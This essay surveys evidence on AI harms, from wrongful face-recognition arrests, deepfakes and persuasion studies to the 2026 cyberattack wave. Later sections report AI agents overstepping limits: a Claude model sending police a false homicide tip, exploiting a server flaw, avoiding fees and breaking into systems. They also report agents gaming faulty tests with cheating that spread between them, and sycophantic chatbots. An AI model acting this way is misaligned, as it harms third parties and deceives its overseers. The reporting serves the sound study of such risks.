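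The ACLU lists 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a case not on the list, that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud although he had not been at the bank. That brings the total to at least 15. Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* gives at least eight.

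Even 15 is a minimum, and the case of Kimberlee Williams shows how easily an arrest can go uncounted. In 2021 Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base when guards found warrants for her arrest from Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank's investigator had emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that facial recognition had produced the name, but police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. According to Yu and Wessler, police also hid the software's role from the court when they applied for a warrant.

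Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job. Her case is the fourth on the ACLU's list by date of arrest, but it was the fourteenth to become known, about five years after the arrest. A defendant who never learns about the search can't complain about it, and someone who accepts a plea deal to get out of jail may never be counted as innocent.

There is no national count of arrests that followed a match, so we can't calculate how often those arrests are wrongful. Biometric Update notes that 263 local police departments were using the Florida system behind Dillon's arrest by mid-2022. In 2023 the head of Clearview AI, which sells a similar system, told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with it. Dividing the 15 wrongful arrests by a million searches would understate the error rate, because most searches don't lead to an arrest.

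The 15 known arrests took place between early 2019 and August 2025. Even if another 100 had gone unnoticed for each of these, the total would be about 1,500 over six and a half years, in a country whose police make several million arrests a year. That would be a serious injustice, but it would affect far fewer people than some of the harms discussed below.

The effect on each person is severe. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota allegedly treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for a warrant. The harm is also unequal. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, and studies have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old. But Biometric Update points out that the best recent algorithms show very small differences between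 groups in government tests.

Better software would not fix the whole problem, because officers have often ignored obvious evidence that they had the wrong person. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for. Florence's police already had a policy that a match is only a lead. In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Detroit has gone further by barring officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has a similar law.

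### Surveillance by the same technology

Wrongful arrests have had most of the publicity, but facial recognition can do harm even when it works perfectly. Greater accuracy helps people whom police might misidentify, and it also makes everyone easier to track.

Police use of facial recognition in London shows the difference between the harm of misidentifying people and the harm of surveilling them. The Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. The force reported scanning about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Judged by its errors, the system did very little damage, but nearly all the scans were of people the police had no reason to look for.

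INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, objects in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* to who is on the watchlists and who authorised them. Children as young as 12 have appeared on British lists. Britain's first permanent facial recognition cameras went live in Croydon, south London, in October 2025, although no act of parliament specifically authorises them. The government's public consultation on a legal framework did not end until February 2026.

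Russian authorities have used facial recognition against dissidents, who fill the database, according to INCLO. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures online and, by his account, used facial recognition cameras to find him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for the protest, which was peaceful. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. The software hadn't made a mistake, since Glukhin was the man the police wanted.

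Chinese police have used facial recognition on whole populations. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that a system in the city of Sanmenxia had checked 500,000 times in one month whether a passing face belonged to a Uyghur. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority, and the state was detaining large numbers of them in the Xinjiang region.

These figures measure exposure. The effect is much harder to count, because it includes people who stay away from a demonstration in case a camera identifies them, and they don't file complaints about it. Democracies have this problem too. Police have used the Florida system to try to identify peaceful protesters, according to *Wired* reporting that Biometric Update cites, and nobody audits it for misuse.

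### Fake news and the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024* in January 2024. The roughly 1,500 experts it surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The report linked the danger to AI and to elections in which close to three billion people would be able to vote. The fear was that convincing fakes would mislead voters on a large scale and perhaps change who won.

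A case that seemed to fit came that month, when thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral fakes or other pieces of AI-made content in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the French and European Union elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

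Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined every case in a database that *Wired* had compiled from elections around the world. Half the cases involved no intent to deceive, such as candidates using AI to translate their own speeches. For the other half, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a real video, and found that it would usually have been low. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, in which cruder fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI ones.

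Their explanation is that most people who share political falsehoods already want to believe them, and that a misleading caption on an old photograph is enough for them. If so, making fakes cheaper and more realistic would change little.

None of these counts measures the effect of fakes on votes. The Turing researchers found no evidence that AI fakes had measurably changed a result, but a small effect in a close election would be almost impossible to detect. Meta's figure leaves out private messages and any fake that its fact-checkers did not recognise. The counts also miss the harm done when people dismiss real pictures as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. Even with these gaps, if there had been enough AI fakes to justify the top place in the Forum's ranking, they should have been easier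 to find. But the Forum's experts were rating every kind of falsehood, so this evidence weakens the case for fearing AI fakes more than it weakens the ranking.

The American midterms of November 2026 were the next big test. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports that in October the two agencies warned of AI-powered cyberattacks on election officials and voters. The warning is evidence of what officials feared, not of what happened. Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis of the 2024 fakes came out a month after that year's American vote, and studies that try to measure effects on voters usually take much longer.

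### What chatbots can do to opinions

A chatbot can answer each voter's objections, which a fake video can't do, and the experiments on chatbots give more cause for concern.

Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that had been told to argue for either Harris or Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). People leaning towards Trump who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved people leaning towards Harris about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points.

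A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 language models, nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement before and after discussing it with a model, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Tailoring the arguments to personal details made little difference. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. The best methods worked mainly by getting models to make more factual claims, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate. A model that combined the most effective methods moved people by about 16 points out of 100, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. When some participants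 were surveyed again a month later, more than a third of the original effect remained.

These effects are large for political persuasion, but they apply to people whom researchers paid to have the conversation. An election effect depends on reach as well:

votes changed = voters × share who have the conversation × share of those who change their vote

Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of 2 percent of the people who talk to it. In an electorate of 10 million, it would change 200,000 votes if everyone talked to it and 2,000 if only 1 percent did. Most people avoid a campaign's chatbot, just as they hang up on canvassers.

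In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is too small to transform politics, and they judged that campaigns could still scale up the ordinary methods more easily.

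Persuasion would reach people much more easily if it came from an assistant they already use. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that about 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election. In their experiment, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine, but those chatbots had no instructions to favour a side. If a company or government slanted a popular assistant, each conversation could still look normal, and counting fakes would not reveal the slant.

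### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud and sexual deepfakes use much the same tools as political fakes, but their victims are easier to count. A person who loses money or finds a fake sexual image of herself online has clearly been harmed, whereas no one can tell which voters a fake video misled.

The best-known fraud was against Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the criminals.

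The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. Reported losses from all internet crime that year were nearly $21 billion, so the AI cases accounted for roughly 4 percent. The true share is probably higher, because a victim may not realise that a voice was synthetic or that software wrote the messages. Deloitte, a consultancy, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure can't be a measure of AI fraud alone, because it is close to the FBI's total for *all* internet crime that year.

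Sexual deepfakes were common before most people had heard of the technology. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornography made without the subject's consent. All the pornographic videos depicted women. Public discussion of deepfakes at the time was mostly about politicians.

The numbers have since become much larger. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in February 2026 that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. The estimate comes from surveys of children, so it includes many who never told the police. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

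A political fake works as intended only if people believe it, and they weigh it against everything else they know about the candidate. A sexual fake of a schoolgirl can humiliate her even if every classmate knows it is fake. Exposure therefore leads much more directly to harm, which helps to explain why the same technology did so much more measurable damage in schools than in elections.

The UNICEF estimate is about 80,000 times the number of known wrongful arrests. Six months in jail is worse than many of the cases in the UNICEF estimate, so the ratio doesn't show which harm is greater. But undercounting of wrongful arrests can't explain a difference that large.

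### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) considered how people might misuse AI over the following five years. At the time, an attacker usually had to choose between a crude attack on many targets and a careful attack on a few, because careful attacks took skilled labour. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do that labour, which would let attackers carry out careful attacks on many targets.

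The five years ended without a wave of automated attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The broad rise in automated attacks came a year later.

On 3 November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software companies were finding and fixing far more security flaws with AI, and attackers could look for the same flaws. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had been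 affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC published no number with that statement, but Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has. Japanese companies must report breaches of personal data within days of discovering them, and the Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the monthly number of reports that involved unauthorised access. The daily rates in the last column are those totals divided by the number of days covered.

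| Month (2026) | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (first 16 days) | 830 | 51.9 |

Companies filed 2,094 reports of data breaches from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the staff of Nippon.com. The daily rate rose about fivefold between September and October. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records. Because that is more than twice Japan's population, many people must appear more than once.

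Part of the October jump may come from the same breach being reported more than once. If a company stores its customers' data with a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report the breach, so an attack on a contractor with many clients could produce many reports. Attacks on such contractors were increasing. MM Research Institute, a private firm, counted fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of cloud services to businesses until the summer and 52 in November, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). One attack that month, on a service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies.

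The firm counted 237 breaches of all kinds in November, far fewer than the regulator received reports of in half of October. The two totals come from different methods, so the lower count doesn't show that the wave was over. The regulator's total also omits some breaches, including those at government bodies and those that banks and telecoms companies report to other ministries.

Neither Japanese count separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *Double Trouble* says only that AI is thought to have helped with many of them. The timing fits what American officials have seen. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, traces AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world back to at least October. An executive order tells federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in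 place of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. She also reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks in which attackers used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies.

Not every failure that autumn should be blamed on AI. Computer outages disrupted several American agencies in the weeks before the FBI's notice, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

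There is strong evidence that attacks have increased, but how much harm they have done is not yet known. Some of the people whose data is in the 260 million leaked records will lose money to fraudsters, perhaps years later and without knowing which breach was responsible, and many will lose nothing. Most of the Japanese breaches were fairly small. Of the 830 reports in October, 588 involved 100,000 people or fewer and 22 involved more than a million, while 197 companies did not yet know how many people were affected.

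According to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had predicted. Because existing defences work, the harm is easier to reduce than one that needs a new kind of defence. But a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, so organisations have much less time to fix their mistakes.

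### Which fears were right

Fears that AI fakes would decide the 2024 elections were overstated. Forecasters focused on how realistic the fakes would be and gave much less thought to whether a lack of realism had been limiting political lying.

Wrongful arrests have happened in the way people feared, and the known cases are grave but few. People underestimated sexual deepfakes, which were already the main use of deepfake technology in 2019. The record on surveillance is more mixed. Brundage and colleagues warned that states would use AI to analyse data on whole populations, and that the danger was greatest under authoritarian governments. Yet the debate about facial recognition in democracies has often been about its errors. Better software can reduce those errors, but it also makes surveillance more powerful.

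The 2018 forecast of automated cyberattacks came true late. When its five years were up, in early 2023, a reader could reasonably have called it a false alarm. Its reasoning was sound, but AI systems could not yet do enough of an attacker's work. AI persuasion may now be in a similar position, since experiments have shown that AI can persuade people but it still lacks reach. A forecaster who marks a fear as overstated should therefore record what kept it from coming true. Better models removed the obstacle to automated cyberattacks, but they may not change the lack of demand that mostly held back election fakes.

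## How to find present harms that go unreported

Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest took about five years to become public, even though there were court records and she knew that something had gone wrong. Many harms leave much less evidence. Forecasters can start with public databases of AI incidents, but they then need to look where reporters rarely can, such as companies' own data, studies that follow people for months, and the findings of official inquiries.

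### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual total stayed under 100 until 2022.

The editors merge all the news reports of one event into a single entry and check that AI played enough of a part. This makes the entries fairly reliable, but a harm is recorded only if someone notices it, a journalist writes about it, a reader submits the article and an editor accepts it. As a result, the entries lean towards English-language media and conspicuous events.

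We can write the count as a product:

recorded incidents = harms that occur × share that journalists report × share of those that reach the database

The total goes up if any of the three goes up. Suppose AI caused 2,330 harms in both 2024 and 2025. If 10 percent of them reached the database in 2024 and 15.5 percent in 2025, the total would rise from 233 to about 361, which is almost the rise we see. Something like this has probably happened to some extent. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, said the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

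The mix of incidents is a bit more informative than the total. Reports of people using AI maliciously have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. If journalists were simply writing more about AI, we would expect all three to rise. But a fall in reports of discrimination doesn't show that discrimination fell, since so much of it goes unreported. The breakdown also depends on a language model's sorting of the incidents, which nobody had fully validated when Booth wrote.

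The database is a poor guide to which AI systems cause harm. More than a third of its incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Facebook's owner, Meta, but usually can't tell which AI tool the scammers used.

A survey of organisations can find some incidents that the press misses. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents at their organisations, and 8 percent reported at least one in 2024, the same share as in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. So incidents may have become more frequent at the organisations that have them, without affecting a larger share of organisations. The survey can't count incidents that organisations haven't noticed.

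The dates in incident databases can also mislead. One entry in the AI Incident Database, about a Claude model that broke into a real company's systems during a security test, is dated 30 July 2026, which is the day Anthropic disclosed the case, not the day it happened. A monthly chart made from such dates partly shows when companies disclose incidents. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the newest year is likely to be the least complete.

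Automatic collection finds more cases but also includes more that did no harm. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather news in many languages, and it counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. It also lists hazards, such as Coxon's resignation. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) classifies a leak of computer code as a hazard while noting no sign of injury or other harm. That follows the OECD's definitions, but anyone who adds hazards to incidents and calls the total "harms" will overcount.

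### Why accumulative harms stay hidden

Better collection of news would not help find harms that involve no event. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why accumulative harms are hard to see: salience, attribution and measurement.

Whether a harm gets noticed depends partly on the evidence it leaves. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, anyone can copy the answer and show it to a reporter. Li and colleagues contrast this with a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so an outside reviewer who read any one of them would probably approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

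It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a harm, because people bring their own troubles to it. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, it may have caused the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.

Measuring how AI affects people's lives is harder than measuring the quality of its answers. A tester can score a thousand answers as acceptable or not. To measure a change in people, researchers have to decide which outcome matters, how long to wait and what to compare it with. Averaging the results can hide severe harm to a small group, but researchers who search through enough small groups will find one that appears harmed only because of chance.

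Li and colleagues argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect. Above all, they want to keep people from concluding that years of daily use are safe just because a sample of a system's answers contained nothing unacceptable.

Li and colleagues make a broader complaint than Crawford and Calo did in 2016. They argue that stories about extinction and stories about particular victims both draw attention away from gradual harm. But they don't rank accumulative harms above existential risk, and they don't count every change in a user as harm, since good advice is supposed to change people. They use research on social media to suggest what to look for, not to prove that chatbots have the same effects.

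The thesis has a weakness, which is that only measurement can establish that people underestimate a harm. Li and colleagues give a good reason to look for accumulative harms, but someone still has to find them.

### What companies can see in their own data

AI companies have records of conversations that no reporter will ever read. In October 2025 OpenAI used its records to estimate how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025), so the number of people is:

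800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week

By the same calculation, about 560,000 people a week (0.07 percent) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million (0.15 percent) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

These numbers are far larger than 362 incidents a year, but they aren't counts of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. In the US government's annual survey of drug use and mental health, around 5 percent of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. Among 800 million users, many would mention such thoughts even if ChatGPT harmed no one. Some of them may have decided to call a helpline because of what it wrote. To find out whether ChatGPT makes people more suicidal, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use it, which OpenAI's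 estimate doesn't do.

The count of 1.2 million may also be wrong. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people a week, a third of the 1.2 million. The system also misses some people who are in danger. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

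In the same post, OpenAI said it had tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automatic grader found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models were likely to get them wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, though outsiders can't work out how much lower. Multiplying the 9 percent of failures by 1.2 million, and concluding that ChatGPT mishandles 108,000 suicidal people every week, would therefore probably overstate the harm.

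A company also finds only the harms it looks for. OpenAI published figures on suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance, but not on people who gradually stop checking what they read or asking their friends for advice. Harms that develop slowly are hard to detect even with access to every message. OpenAI has written elsewhere that the signs can be "subtle, spread across messages" or hidden in ordinary conversations.

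### What developers disclose about their systems

Developers can also search their records for things their systems did. In July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model filled in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

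According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, but the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Without Anthropic's disclosure, they would have had no reason to look at an old spam message again and no way to tell that an AI had written it.

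The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone's server, or avoided a fee to access data. In most of the cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and may well be right, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for it because it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

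Even a developer that wants to find such cases can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, and came across the batch only while preparing files for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which a first scan had found signs of internet access, and it found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

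The wider search is reassuring, although Anthropic used one of its own models to judge its models' behaviour. It also shows how much work disclosure takes. Most developers have published nothing comparable, and legal duties to report cover only the most serious incidents. A forecaster who ranks companies by the number of incidents they disclose will therefore tend to list the companies that search hardest as having the most incidents, and any company that never searches as having none.

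### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers need to follow people for weeks or months to find out whether using a chatbot changed them. They can't learn this from a company's data or disclosures. Ideally, they also assign people at random to different kinds of use, so that the groups are alike at the start.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke and what sort of conversations they had. In the updated results, none of these conditions had a significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse on measures such as loneliness.

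That last finding doesn't show that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, though it could easily become a headline saying so. Nobody assigned the amount of use at random, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The lack of an effect from the conditions doesn't prove that chatbots are safe either, because everyone in the trial used one and we can't tell how they would have felt without it.

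*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how sycophantic chatbots, which tend to affirm whatever their users think, affect people's close relationships. It reports five studies with a total of 3,075 people. The longest lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the American population. By the end, people were nearly as likely to go to the sycophantic chatbot for personal advice as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions.

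When people could choose between styles of chatbot, most preferred the sycophantic one. They didn't think its advice was better, but it made them feel most understood. People who like what is happening to them won't complain, so if this is a harm, it won't reach newspapers or incident databases. It is less clear how serious the harm is. Asking a chatbot for advice may be sensible, and three weeks is too short to show whether the drop in satisfaction grows or fades.

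Whether a chatbot looks harmful can depend on what researchers measure and what they compare it with. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students messaged a chatbot, messaged another student or wrote in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, but after two weeks, only those who had messaged another student were less lonely. The chatbot would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only mood, and it might have looked harmful if they had compared it only with messaging another student, even though the loneliness results showed only that it didn't help.

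Other studies are more worrying. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults which suggests that conversations with a chatbot can leave people lonelier. A year-long study of more than 2,000 people, covered by 404 Media, also linked more chatbot use with more loneliness, though that link has the same problem as the one in Fang's trial. However, Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness for a while after each use. These findings are consistent with chatbots comforting people in the moment and doing little or some damage over longer periods, but I would not put much weight on any one number yet.

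Trials also tend to miss rare harms. At OpenAI's rate, only one or two of Fang's 981 participants would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A trial would need to be far larger to detect whether a chatbot made that outcome more or less common.

### Loss of skill

Following people over time can also reveal whether they get worse at a job after software starts helping them. The best-known case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers and deaths. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

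*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

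The drop in adenoma detection in this study shows up only when someone adds up the results of hundreds of examinations. No patient could have known that anything was wrong, and a doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't know it is there. If it becomes cancer years later, nobody will blame software that was switched off during the examination.

It may not be a loss of skill, however. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. Even a real loss of skill harms patients only when the AI is off. If doctors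 find more adenomas with AI and nearly always have it, patients could still be better off overall.

### Official inquiries

Some harms come to light only when investigators can demand documents and question officials. In two of the best-known cases, both often included on lists of AI scandals, governments wrongly claimed money back from their citizens.

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. From 2013 the tax authority had scored applications for risk using a model trained on past cases. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but couldn't see why those applications had scored highly. One factor was whether the applicant had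 Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority found the use of this factor discriminatory.

AI helped decide whom officials investigated, but not what happened to them next. As officials and courts applied the rules, a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials also targeted groups of parents because of the childcare agency they used. Without the model, fewer foreign parents might have come under suspicion, but the punishment would have been just as harsh.

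Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. The scheme did not need AI, and its error was simple arithmetic. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six months and truthfully reported no income. The system could spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 every two weeks, and treat her as having hidden earnings while on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

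The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. Each got what looked like an ordinary debt notice, and many assumed the mistake was theirs and paid. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

A forecaster should not include Robodebt's victims in a total of AI harms, but the case shows how one error in an automated system can affect hundreds of thousands of people while each of them sees only a private dispute. A machine learning system could make the same kind of error, and it would probably be harder to explain than Robodebt's income averaging.

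Inquiries are slow and usually begin only after victims, lawyers and journalists have done a lot of work. Australian newspapers were reporting complaints about Robodebt by early 2017, six years before the royal commission finished. Less powerful investigations can also fail. Australia's ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. Private companies face such scrutiny less often than governments, so a lender whose system had a similar fault might never have to explain it.

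### Experiments before deployment

All of these methods find harm after it has begun, but researchers can sometimes find a problem earlier by recreating the conditions in which people will use a system. This is especially useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, because companies increasingly run them together but usually test them one at a time.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent got a programming problem and some tests for checking its code. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault. They cheated if they wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

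Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work and whether each piece had been accepted. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The table shows how the number of accepted cheats in the record affected three of OpenAI's models.

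| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna is surprisingly high for agents that had seen no cheating. Another of the experiments suggests the reason was a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record when it was left out.

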